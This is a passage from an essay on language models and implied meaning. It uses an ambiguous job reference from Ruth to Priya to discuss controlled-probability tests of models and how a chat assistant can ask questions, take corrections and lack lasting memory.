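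Futrell and Mahowald describe a method that would help here. To test whether a model has learned that a verb agrees with its subject, researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The correct verb is "are" because the subject is "keys", but a model that relies only on the nearest noun, "cabinet", will favor "is". Futrell and Mahowald argue that with enough careful comparisons like this, researchers can infer underlying structure in either a brain or a network.

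The same method would work on Ruth's message. One version of a story would introduce her as the ward sister who worked beside Tom, and another as the clerk who drew up the rota. Everything else, including her text, would stay the same. A model that relies on the phrase will give "That bad?" about the same probability in both versions. A model that keeps track of what Ruth could know and what Priya knows about her will give it a lower probability when Ruth and Priya both know that Ruth was the clerk. *DRInQ* (2026) uses similar controlled changes of context to test implied meaning. Running the comparison on an open base model would also show how much the model had learned before any instruction tuning.

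A series of such comparisons would probably show that a model handles some arrangements of people and beliefs and not others. The main advantage of treating understanding as a matter of degrees and kinds is that it allows for partial success. People are uneven too, and someone who is excellent at spotting irony may be hopeless at remembering who has been told what.

### An assistant in the conversation

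Most people now use language models as assistants, which do take part in exchanges. Suppose Priya pastes in Ruth's message and asks whether it is a bad reference. The assistant can ask how closely Ruth worked with Tom. In the earlier calculation, a reader who couldn't tell put the chance that Tom is a poor nurse at 29%. If Priya answers that they shared a ward, the figure rises to 67%, and if she answers that Ruth did the rota, it falls to 20%. No reader, however well trained, could get this information from the message alone.

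Priya can also correct the assistant. If it starts drafting a rejection letter and she writes "No, I only wanted your opinion", her correction becomes part of the text the model uses for the rest of the conversation. The assistant's words affected her, and her reaction changes what it writes next. This meets part of Bisk and colleagues' condition, which no base model meets while it trains on a fixed corpus.

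Other parts are missing or weaker. The correction usually doesn't change the model's weights, so unless a memory feature stores a note about it, the assistant may repeat the mistake with Priya the next day. Developers can train later models on people's ratings, but ratings preserve little of the exchange. Bisk and colleagues wanted a learner with a continuing history of its own. An assistant that starts each conversation afresh builds little common ground with Priya, while Ruth has known her for years.

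The assistant is also talking with Priya, not with Ruth, whose meaning is in doubt. In relation to Ruth, it is like someone reading over Priya's shoulder. It can suggest that Priya ask her. An assistant with access to email could even write to Ruth itself, which would make repair possible. But Ruth might be more guarded with a program, or with an employer's software, than with an old friend, so her answer could be less frank than the one Priya would get by phoning her.
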